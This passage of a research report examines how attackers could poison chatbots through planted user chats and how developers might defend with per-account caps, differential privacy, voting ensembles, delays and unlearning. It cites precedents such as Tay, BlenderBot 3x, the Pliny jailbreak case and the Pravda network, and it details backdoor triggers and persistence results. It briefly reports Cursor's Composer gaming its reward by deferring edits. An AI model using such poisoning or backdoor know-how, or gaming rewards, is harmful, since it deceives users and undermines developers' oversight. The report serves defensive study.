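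Fake accounts can also defeat a minimum group size. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that planted chats could satisfy the minimum in a local copy of Clio. They argue that such systems need formal guarantees. Anthropic considers it possible but impractical to skew a study's results by planting chats. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) points out that the attacker would not know which weeks the study covered, and that the chats would have to survive random sampling and human review. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future studies, after outside testers identified a popular open-source project from one group's description.

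### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result of a calculation. Researchers developed it to protect people's privacy, but it also limits how much any one person can manipulate the result.

Suppose *D* and *D*′ are two collections of chats that differ only in what one user wrote. A training method *M* is differentially private at the level of the user if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

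Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

The probabilities come from random noise that the method adds during training. *S* could be, for example, all the models that tell people koalas hibernate. A smaller ε puts a tighter limit on one user's influence. Practical methods usually also add a tiny allowance, δ, to the right-hand side.

If *k* users work together, they can change the probability by a factor of at most e^(*k*ε), because replacing each user's chats changes it by a factor of at most e^ε.

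| Colluding accounts | Largest factor, ε = 1 | Largest factor, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 148 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 22,026 |

Suppose that, without the attacker, training would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a model that believes koalas hibernate. With ε = 1, one account could raise that chance to at most 2.7 in 10,000, but for ten accounts the guarantee would allow a chance close to 100%. The developer would need ε = 0.1 to limit ten accounts to the influence one account has at ε = 1, and ε = 0.001 to do the same for a thousand. Fake accounts therefore weaken this guarantee much faster than they weaken a cap.

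The usual way to achieve differential privacy in training limits the size of each example's effect and adds noise. If *g*ᵢ is the change to the model's parameters that example *i* calls for, the method computes

update = (1/*B*) × [Σ *g*ᵢ × min(1, *C*/‖*g*ᵢ‖) + noise]

Here *B* is the number of examples in the batch and ‖*g*ᵢ‖ is the size of the change from example *i*. Any change larger than *C* shrinks to size *C*, so an unusually surprising example can't dominate the update. The noise is proportional to *C*, the largest change one example can make, which helps hide the effect of any single example.

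This protects single examples, but a chat user may contribute many. *How to DP-fy Your Data* describes two solutions. A developer can use an algorithm that treats all of a user's examples as one unit, or it can cap each user at *b* examples and apply the rule for groups, which turns a guarantee of ε for each example into *b*ε for each user. With InstructGPT's cap of 200, a developer that wanted ε = 1 for each user would need ε = 0.005 for each example.

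### What private training costs

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) shows how far private training had come by late 2025. Its developers describe the 1-billion-parameter model as the largest openly released language model trained with differential privacy from the start. They trained it on the same 13-trillion-token dataset as an earlier Gemma 2 model. The table compares it with two models trained without differential privacy, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's much older GPT-2.

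| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

VaultGemma's developers conclude that private training produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma used an older training recipe than Gemma 3, which may explain some of the gap between them. Private training also needed very large batches of about 518,000 sequences each.

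The general knowledge score is especially low, plausibly because a method that prevents a few examples from changing the model will have trouble learning anything that appears only a few times, whether it is a true fact or a planted falsehood. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) addresses the related problem of private models making things up.

VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee has ε of at most 2, but it covers only one sequence of 1,024 tokens, so it offers little protection against a determined attacker. The 250 documents that created a backdoor in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues would fill about 410 such sequences. For that many sequences, the guarantee only limits the change in the probability of any outcome to a factor of e^820, which is too large to rule anything out. The developers tested about a million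 training samples and found no sign that VaultGemma had memorised any of them, but they did not test whether someone could plant a backdoor.

In the experiments in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019), private training limited the damage from attacks more than its theoretical guarantee required, although protection weakened as the attacker poisoned more data. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes an early study in which private training gave some protection against certain poisoning attacks but did poorly against backdoors. It also cites a later study by Jagielski and Oprea, who concluded that differential privacy could not serve as a defence against poisoning on its own.

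A developer worried only about its users' chats could pretrain on web text in the ordinary way and apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning on chats. VaultGemma's developers criticise this approach because the model may already have memorised private information from the web, but that does not affect how much a chat user can influence the model. Private fine-tuning would still lower quality. Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* that the standard method makes fine-tuning less efficient and the final model less accurate. They try to reduce these losses by having a second learning system adjust the clipping and noise during training.

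The choice of unit remains a problem in newer work. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) applies differential privacy to training with rewards, but its guarantee covers each individual prompt. An attacker who sent 50 prompts would count as 50 units unless the developer added a limit per user.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Another kind of defence trains many separate models and combines their predictions by vote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into non-overlapping parts and trains one classifier on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to one part, so one planted example can affect only one classifier and change only one vote.

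Suppose a developer trains 101 classifiers to label messages as harmful or acceptable. For one message, 80 vote "harmful" and 21 vote "acceptable". An attacker who planted 29 examples could change at most 29 votes, leaving 51 against 50, and the label would stay the same. Thirty planted examples might be enough to reverse it. If the winning label has *v*₁ votes and the runner-up has *v*₂, the result is safe against

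*r* = (*v*₁ − *v*₂ − 1)/2

planted examples, rounded down, even if ties go to the runner-up. In this case *r* is 29. Researchers call this a certified guarantee because it holds whatever the planted examples contain. It also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes, provided that the trigger wouldn't change the label without any poisoned training data.

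The developer could adapt this to chats by putting everything from one account into the same part. The guarantee would then cover 29 accounts, no matter how many messages each one sent, but an attacker with 30 fake accounts could still get past it.

The method needs a task that a model can learn from a small share of the data. On MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, Levine and Feizi guaranteed the label of at least half the test images against more than 500 planted images. That requires more than 1,000 classifiers, each trained on fewer than 60 images on average. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the guarantee covered only nine planted images. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general rule that would explain this difference, which is that if learning a task takes at least *n* clean examples, no defence can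 tolerate more than roughly *N*/*n* planted ones in a dataset of *N*. If that is right, voting is close to the best possible defence, and tasks that take more examples to learn will always be easier to poison.

This method works poorly for chatbots. A developer would have to train dozens of complete models, each on a small fraction of the data, and then run all of them. Their answers would also be hard to count, because two models can give the same answer in different words. The models could vote on one token at a time, but the guarantee would then have to hold at every step of the reply.

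Open-ended questions also produce narrow margins. If 101 models each named a good brand of pencil, the winner might have 12 votes and Larkfield nine. The guarantee would then hold against only one planted example. Voting is better suited to smaller models in the training pipeline, such as a safety classifier or a reward model that chooses between two replies.

### Which of these methods developers use on chats

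In a documented case from 2022, OpenAI capped each user's share of the training data for InstructGPT. Other developers may have caps too, but King and colleagues found no company policy that explained how chats are processed before training.

The documented uses of agreement thresholds and differential privacy on chats are for analysis. Anthropic still uses Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights, and recently let three outside research groups use it to study about 250,000 conversations each, according to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Tamkin and colleagues had thought it difficult to apply differential privacy to text summaries as detailed as Clio's. Liu, Cohen and colleagues then built a similar system at Google that does so, described in *Urania* (2025). Google has since used that system to study what people ask its image generator for, according to *How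 are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

Google has also trained models with differential privacy, including VaultGemma, but VaultGemma learned from web pages, code and scientific articles rather than users' conversations. Levine and Feizi's evidence for partitioning and voting comes from image classifiers.

A developer could disclose more about these limits than about its filters. Someone who knows how a filter works can write text to get past it, but someone who knows the cap is ten examples per account still needs nine accounts to plant 90.

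## What does the delay between chat and training change?

The delay between a chat and the training that uses it gives the developer time to examine stored chats with newer tools than it had when they arrived, and to discard any it distrusts. After training, the delay helps the attacker, who may have left the service long ago. Deleting a planted chat at that point doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

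### From hours to years

Cursor's coding tools have the shortest delays described here, about two hours for Tab and five for Composer. Users usually react to a Composer edit within an hour. Jackson and colleagues train on those reactions quickly, partly because their method works best on data from the same version of the model they are training. That limits how long Cursor could hold data back to inspect it.

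Anthropic publishes dates for Claude's training data as a whole but not for the chats in it. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5, and ShiftMag's *Gian Segato, Anthropic* (2026) dates the model's release to 9 June. By these dates, its newest training text was four or five months old at release. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 have the same cutoff, so a chat from February 2026 may have come too late to be used in training any of the three.

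The gap was much shorter for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure under EU rules, confirms that the company trained the model on data from users' interactions. Some of the training data dates from July 2026, and Anthropic released the model in the EU on 23 July, so that data was at most about three weeks old at release. The July data may not have included any chats, since Anthropic was also still crawling the web that month.

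Other chats are used for training after a much longer delay. Tülu 3, published in 2024, was trained on WildChat conversations dating back to April 2023. Anthropic can keep a chat for training for five years. Anthropic first let users accept this rule in August 2025, so in December 2026 the chats under the rule are at most about 15 months old, except for older conversations that users have resumed.

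By late 2030 the store could span the full five years. If traffic grows at a rate *g* and a developer samples at random from the last *R* years, the average age of a sampled chat is

*A* = 1/*g* − *R*/(e^(*gR*) − 1)

If a developer keeps chats for five years and traffic doubles every year (*g* ≈ 0.69), the average chat is about 1.3 years old at training. With constant traffic, it would be 2.5 years old. Both figures would be lower if the developer favored recent chats.

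### What the attacker loses by waiting

An attacker who plants the koala claim gets no sign that the developer has used it. When a new model comes out, the attacker can ask it what koalas do in winter, but if it answers correctly, the attacker won't know why the poisoning failed. The developer may never have sampled the chats, a filter may have removed them, or a newer model may have rewritten the replies. Each would call for a different change to the attack, and testing any change would take another release. Researchers who study poisoning can instead train dozens of models and compare them.

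The attacker also has to submit a text before knowing which filters and which model it will encounter. A developer can build a filter in 2027 for an attack first described in 2026, then run it over chats from 2025. The new model may know more about koalas than the old one did. It may also not be built from the old one. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. Anything planted in an earlier model's parameters could reach such a model only through its training data.

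Long retention gives each planted chat more chances to be selected for training, but the effects may not accumulate across models. Suppose 500 planted chats are in storage, and each new model's training set includes a random 5% of them. After ten models, the developer will have used about 200 of the chats at least once, but each model will have been trained on only about 25. That is fewer than the 50 to 90 examples that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. The effects would accumulate only if the developer trained each new model starting from the previous one.

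### What the attacker gains

A poisoned request to shorten a paragraph about koalas harms nobody when the attacker sends it, so a system that checks for misuse has no reason to block it. The harm comes months later, in a stranger's conversation with a model trained on the chat, with no visible link to the original request. By then the attacker may have closed the account and given up the phone number used to register it.

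A date-based trigger, like the one Pallakonda and colleagues tested, would add a second delay. The model could pass every test before release and change its behaviour a year later, unless the testers happened to try future dates.

### Whether planted behaviour survives later training

If a planted chat enters pretraining, its effect on the model has to survive post-training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted. The researchers then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and DPO on clean data. The planted documents imitated chats in the formats of five other chatbots, not the format the researchers' own models would use, because a real attacker wouldn't know how the developer formats conversations.

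They tried four attacks, each on its own set of models.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of replies |
| Repeating the text the model was given, which may be private | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe replies |
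| Favouring one product, or stating a false comparison | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

The last attack is the closest to the koala claim and the pencil bias. It covered 50 product comparisons, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Texas is larger than California. For each comparison, the researchers planted answers to 40 questions and tested the model on ten new ones. They measured which of two replies the model assigned a higher probability, so the result doesn't show how often the model would bring up the claim unprompted.

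The attack on safety training often made the models produce incoherent text when the trigger was present, rather than behave as intended. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, may have been too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour.

The gibberish attack worked about as well with 0.01% planted text as with 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%. In the researchers' dataset, 0.001% is one million tokens, or about 1,400 average WildChat exchanges. They tested the other three attacks only at 0.1%, which is about 136,000 exchanges. If those attacks need a fixed share of the training data, poisoning 0.1% of an 11-trillion-token dataset would take about 15 million exchanges.

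*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports that backdoors can persist much more strongly than the success rates of 1% to 13% given earlier suggest. Rates that low are typical of its rare trigger string. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking kind of file path, a 4-billion-parameter model carried out the planted command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. Post-training barely changed this rate, which was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

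That result came from documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose. When the researchers planted chat transcripts that demonstrated the behaviour, the rate was only 3.2%. They suggest that transcripts teach a habit of responding, which clean chats can overwrite, while prose teaches a belief that later training never contradicts. Stored chats look more like the transcripts, which had the weaker effect. But chats can also contain prose, and the transcripts that Zhang and colleagues planted did shift their models' beliefs.

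The attack's success rate with the prose documents and the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues, however, found that planted product comparisons faded more in larger models after fine-tuning. The two studies planted different behaviours and measured them differently, so it is unclear which trend would hold for a large chatbot.

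Success also depends on chance, so an attacker could plant the same text twice and get quite different results. With the rare trigger, the success rate averaged 10.5% over three training runs, but one run reached 20.0%.

### Repeated rounds of training

A developer may keep training a model for many rounds after it picks up a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied this in models that fix software. They gave each model a backdoor that worked 100% of the time, then applied 3,000 updates of clean fine-tuning and 150 steps of reinforcement learning. They also tested a version that the attacker had strengthened in advance to resist clean training.

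| Parameters | Simple backdoor, after fine-tuning | Simple, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the drop in the backdoors' success rates, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. In one variant of the test that placed the trigger near the start of the task, reinforcement learning raised the simple backdoor's success rate in the largest model from 6% to 12%.

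Zhan and colleagues explain the erosion with an approximation. Let *B* be the model's loss on the planted behaviour, so that a lower *B* means a stronger backdoor. After one small update on clean data,

*B*(after) ≈ *B*(before) − η(*g* · *h*)

Here η is the learning rate, *g* is the gradient of the backdoor's loss and *h* is the gradient of the clean loss. Clean training strengthens the backdoor when the two gradients point in similar directions, making the product positive, and weakens it when they point in opposing directions. The strengthened version starts with a lower *B*, and its gradient conflicts less with clean training.

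Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, applied the same idea to the choice of trigger. They planted backdoors in three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters while training them to judge whether a text was positive or negative. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of that task, followed by programming and maths. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the success rate of a simple trigger made of rare tokens fell from 87% to 4% after the first round and 2% after the second. A trigger optimised for persistence still worked 99% to 100% of the time in all three models.

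During the second round, the researchers mixed in some clean examples of the original task, a common way to stop a model from forgetting old skills. This also helped preserve the backdoor. When they left the examples out, the optimised trigger's success in the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67%, and accuracy on the original task fell as well.

In both studies, the attacker trains the model before the developer receives it, and computing the optimised trigger requires the model's gradients. A chat user can't train the model or access its gradients, so the simple backdoors, which mostly faded, are a better indication of what a chat user could achieve. A few planted chats might never produce a backdoor as strong as even these were at the start.

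### Tracing and removing chats before training

Each stored chat belongs to an account, so a developer that finds one planted chat can also remove the sender's others, which it could rarely do with web comments. Deliberately delaying training gives the developer more time to find these accounts. Suppose it finds and bans half of the remaining malicious accounts every three months. If it trains only on chats that are at least six months old, it will have removed three quarters of those accounts before their chats could enter a training set. However, the model will learn nothing from the latest six months of requests.

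Tracing requires some link between a training example and an account. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep training copies for up to five years "in a de-identified format". The page doesn't specify whether these copies keep a code that groups chats from the same account. If so, staff could remove everything an account had contributed without knowing whose it was. Otherwise, they would have to search for each chat by its text, which is hard when the text is ordinary, such as a sentence about koalas.

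Cursor has far less time to inspect its data, but it can correct a mistake faster. Composer once learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. On a five-hour cycle, a correction like that can reach users the same day.

### Undoing the effect after training

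Deleting a Claude chat or opting out of training has no effect on models that Anthropic has already trained or is training. A developer that discovers planted content after training has begun can retrain or patch the model, or try to make it unlearn the content.

**Retraining** is the most reliable choice, provided the developer can identify all the planted chats. If the chats were used only in fine-tuning, the developer can go back to the pretrained model and repeat the later stages. Pretraining is much harder to repeat. A developer that saved copies of the model during pretraining could restart from the last copy made before the first planted chat, but this saves little work if the chats were scattered at random. The first of *n* chats then appears on average 1/(*n* + 1) of the way through, which for 250 chats is after 0.4% of the run. If the developer had used users' chats only in the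 last tenth of pretraining, it would have to repeat only that tenth.

Retraining one poisoned model may not be enough to remove the poison. Anthropic's disclosure for Opus 5 lists text written by the company's own unreleased models among the training data. If one of those models had been poisoned, Anthropic would also have to check the text that model wrote for training later ones.

**Targeted unlearning** adjusts the finished model to remove specific knowledge or behaviour, for instance by making the planted replies less likely while keeping other answers the same. It would cost far less than retraining, but it is uncertain how reliably it would remove planted content from a large chatbot in 2026. Success is also hard to verify, because the developer can test only for what it knows about. A team that has discovered "marmalade Tuesday" can check whether the phrase still produces rhymes, but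 the same attacker may have planted a second phrase.

**A patch** leaves the planted content in place but is meant to keep it from showing in the model's behavior. One kind is further training on clean data. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, simple backdoors still worked 7% to 20% of the time after this training. Training longer on the same data weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model but didn't eliminate it. A developer that knows the false claim or the trigger could probably do better by training on corrections aimed at it. For models that act on a computer, *Agentic Backdoors* recommends checking commands before they run and asking a person to approve risky ones. Those checks would not catch a wrong answer about koalas, because it involves no command.

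Developers could find out before an attack how much of this work they would face. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding harmless backdoors to large training runs at several poisoning rates and checking which survive to the end. Only the developer can run this test on its real pipeline, and it could place the backdoors in stored chats.

### How long to keep the evidence

Deleting chats quickly protects users if someone steals a company's records, but it also destroys the evidence an investigator would need. Fable 5 came out at least four months after its data cutoff. A company that kept chats for only 30 days would have deleted the original chats before the public could notice anything wrong with the model.

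Anthropic keeps some records for longer, but they are more useful for investigating other kinds of abuse. It keeps chats flagged by its safety systems for up to two years, and the scores those systems assign for up to seven. The systems would probably flag few planted chats. Even if they flagged one, an investigator in the third year might find only its score.

The same conflict led Anthropic to change its rules for some business customers, whose data it previously didn't keep. Since 9 June 2026, these customers have had to accept 30 days of storage to use the company's most capable models, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). It argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Staff can't read the stored chats by default, and a tamper-proof log records each time an approved reviewer opens one.

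That policy is about misuse of finished models, but its argument also applies to planted chats, because 400 requests about hibernating koalas from linked accounts might be suspicious even though a single request wouldn't be. However, 30 days would usually be too short to connect those requests to a model released months later.

The Stack reports that Anthropic is working with more than 100 customers on an alternative in which chats stay on the customer's own systems and Anthropic's software monitors them there. OpenAI has described similar technology. This could ease the conflict for businesses, but a developer that wants to train on consumer chats needs its own copies.

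For those chats, a developer could store the link to the user's account separately from the content. It could give each training example a coded account number that only investigators could look up, and record which models were trained on that example. The record could outlast the account and would let staff trace a planted claim years later, but it would also keep every honest user's "de-identified" chats traceable for just as long.

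## Has anyone planted content this way, and who would have reason to?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone changing a later language model by planting content in consumer chats. Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on the integrity of AI models are already happening, but their example involves text in public code repositories. Other precedents come close. Meta trained a chatbot on conversations that included many hostile ones, and spammers and propagandists have tried to influence AI systems by other routes.

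### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

A successful attack could easily go unnoticed. If a chatbot claims that koalas hibernate, most people will take it for an ordinary mistake. Banerjee and Aarne point out that poisoned data leaves no obvious trace in the finished model, whereas security tools can flag a change to conventional software. The attacker may not know whether the attack worked either, since a new model's answers don't show which chats it learned from.

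A developer that found planted chats would have little reason to announce it, because the news could embarrass the company, encourage imitators and warn the attacker. Companies do sometimes disclose attacks, as Anthropic did with the campaigns to copy Claude, but it's easier for a company to disclose an attack it has caught than one that has already altered its product.

The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against many successful attacks than against a single one. If each successful attack had a 5% chance of becoming public, one attack would stay secret 95% of the time, so the lack of reports would be almost no evidence against it. The chance of every attack staying secret would fall to 36% for 20 attacks (0.95²⁰) and 0.6% for 100. The 5% is a guess, but the pattern would be the same for any such figure. The lack of reports is even weaker evidence against failed attempts, because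 they have no effects for the public to notice.

### The conversations that trained BlenderBot's successor

The closest documented precedent is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta put online for adults in the United States in August 2022. Meta planned to keep training it on its conversations, but in large batches rather than while people were using it (*BlenderBot 3*, 2022). *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes the successor, BlenderBot 3x, which learned from the chats of people who had agreed to share them.

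Many of those people tried to provoke the chatbot. The researchers analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They classed 60,128 of them (26%) as adversarial because a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages in each. Paid reviewers judged 23.0% of the human messages in these conversations inappropriate, compared with 4.8% in the rest.

The team then tried several ways of using the data on a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version. The score below is based on a reward model's ratings of the chatbot's replies.

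| Data added to training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.3% |
| All the users' messages | 79.0% |
| All the chatbot's replies | 84.2% |
| Replies, with users' own ratings | 85.1% |
| Replies, rated by a model trained on users' ratings | 89.5% |
| Replies, rated by a model also trained on paid reviewers' labels and safety data | 90.4% |

Training on everything that users typed made the model worse. Hostile messages may not explain the whole drop, since Xu and colleagues note that the test measured the chatbot's side of the conversation, and people write differently from chatbots. Choosing among the chatbot's replies worked much better. That result may be inflated, because the reward model that rated the training data also graded the test, but human judges also found that the finished BlenderBot 3x had improved, rating 94.4% of its replies as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot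 3.

The researchers also tried to identify users who gave misleading ratings by comparing each user's ratings with a model's predictions, and dropped those whose ratings differed too often. This raised the reward model's accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%, perhaps because most ratings were sincere even in adversarial conversations. When users in those conversations gave a reply a thumbs-up, paid reviewers also called it good 80.9% of the time, compared with 91.7% in ordinary conversations.

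BlenderBot 3x shows that a developer can receive many hostile chats, and that careless training on them can damage a model. It doesn't show that anyone was trying to influence the next model. Most of the hostile users were presumably amusing themselves with the current one, and their abuse was much easier to detect than planted content phrased as a polite request would be. The researchers didn't test whether the new model had picked up a planted belief or a backdoor.

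### How much did Tay learn?

Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting abuse within hours of its release on Twitter in March 2016. NIST counts the incident as poisoning, but it is unclear how much Tay learned from the people who attacked it.

Many of Tay's worst posts required no learning. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reports that many of the most glaring examples came from a "repeat after me" game, in which Tay posted whatever a user dictated. In one exchange, Tay declined to make an antisemitic remark, so the user switched to the game. Other users exploited a feature that circled a face in a photograph and added a caption.

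Some posts are harder to explain as dictation. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), Tay also absorbed abusive language and repeated it unprompted. For example, when asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it brought up Hitler. Tay may have learned that association from users, but it could also have come from the public data Microsoft trained it on before the release. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) blames a coordinated attack that "exploited a vulnerability in Tay" but doesn't identify the vulnerability. On this evidence, dictation explains many of the worst posts, but nobody outside Microsoft can tell how many of the others Tay learned from users.

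Tay's attackers got an immediate reward, unlike someone who plants a chat for a future model. They could see each offensive post, share it on message boards such as 4chan and attract more people to join in.

### Spammers and Gmail

Gmail's spam filter provides better evidence of deliberate attempts to corrupt training data. Users can mark a message as "not spam", and the filter learns from these reports. Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that advanced spam groups regularly reported huge numbers of their own emails as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

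In earlier academic work, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made another spam filter, SpamBayes, useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. Bursztein describes attempts on Gmail but doesn't report that any of them worked.

Like chat poisoners, the spammers used an ordinary feature open to any customer. But they labeled emails and did not have to coax a chatbot into writing anything. They also had a commercial reason to persist and could check their progress by sending spam to their own Gmail account.

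### Pliny's repository and DeepSeek

The best-known claim about a modern language model concerns Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous publisher of jailbreaks (prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules). In January 2025, a prompt that mentioned Pliny got DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model to drop its restrictions. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) attribute this to a public code repository where Pliny had collected jailbreaks for more than 25 models. They say the prompt worked without live internet access, so R1 must have learned the jailbreaks in training.

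This explanation is plausible because developers collect public code, but the post doesn't establish it. The prompt named Pliny and told the model to find out how he had freed other models, then do the same to itself. A model could follow that instruction because its training data included ordinary news and discussion about Pliny, or because the instruction was an effective jailbreak. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator don't report trying a different name in the prompt, comparing the model with one trained before the repository existed, or confirming with DeepSeek that it had used the repository.

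A similar case shows how easily observers can confuse training with search. Around the same time, Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene lyrics, and some people attributed them to poisoned training data. Pliny said he had used the model's search tool to fetch text he'd put online months earlier. Security researcher Vitaly Simonovich classifies this as indirect prompt injection in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*. He adds that the same text could become data poisoning if a model learned from it.

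Banerjee and Aarne present the DeepSeek case as a successful backdoor by one person acting alone, but the original account doesn't fully support that. Even if they are right, Pliny's text was on the public web, where any developer could copy it, rather than in DeepSeek's own chat logs.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the largest known effort that researchers have linked to influencing chatbots. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes it as a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024, and cites a count of 3.6 million articles that the network published that year. The sites mostly recycle material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the sites seemed designed to reach chatbots more than people, according to Axios'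 *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributes this to training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to "retrieved data", which a chatbot looks up while answering.

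*LLMs grooming or data voids* disputes the size of the effect. Its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. The study criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The study attributes them to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have published little about, so a search returns whatever is available. The citations are good evidence about search but weaker evidence about training, because a model that had learned a false claim from Pravda could repeat it without citing anything. To tell whether a claim came from search or training, researchers would need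 to ask the same questions with search turned off.

Later studies also point mainly to search:

- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, chose subjects with little mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in 70% and 71% of their answers. The choice of subjects probably explains much of the difference from the earlier 5%.
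- Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants around Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The rate did not rise before the vote, and the researchers mostly blame the way assistants find sources.

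Some Pravda articles may still have entered training sets, since developers copy the web in bulk. The developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual European model, thought this likely enough that they filtered out domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network's. Developers can't filter out planted chats this way, because the chats have no web address for outside investigators to expose.

### Who might try it

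Banerjee and Aarne rank possible attackers on AI models in general. They consider states the most likely, because states have strategic motives, large budgets and experience with sabotage. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely, and expect misaligned AI systems with internal access to become a threat in the near future. They think financially motivated criminals are unlikely to attack models, because ransomware and theft pay better.

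Most of these attackers have more obvious routes than chats. Banerjee and Aarne argue that poisoning post-training data usually takes an insider, because most of it is private. In a footnote, they make an exception for developers that learn from user interactions, because users generate that data, which makes it "semi-public". Their example is the kind of thumbs-up attack that Hillel and colleagues tested. Most of the large consumer chatbots train on chats by default, so the exception applies to most of them.

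**States** have the strongest motive and could afford the accounts, but the known Russian campaigns have focused on websites. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises the investigation in Ukrainian. The documents describe plans for imitations of Wikipedia and a German project of about 200,000 pages, all meant to influence both search engines and chatbots. A website can influence a chatbot's answers as soon as the chatbot finds it, and it can also reach human readers. Planted chats would be easier for a state to keep secret, because only the chatbot company can look through its logs, whereas researchers uncovered the Pravda network by looking at public pages. The public record would therefore suggest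 a preference for websites even if some states were using both.

**Pranksters** have the strongest record of taking part in similar attacks. Besides attacking Tay, 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017, as Bursztein recounts. They could also get around a per-account cap without buying accounts, because a popular post might persuade thousands of real people to send one message each. But the same post would alert the developer, and copied messages are easy to remove. The long wait for a result also makes the prank less appealing.

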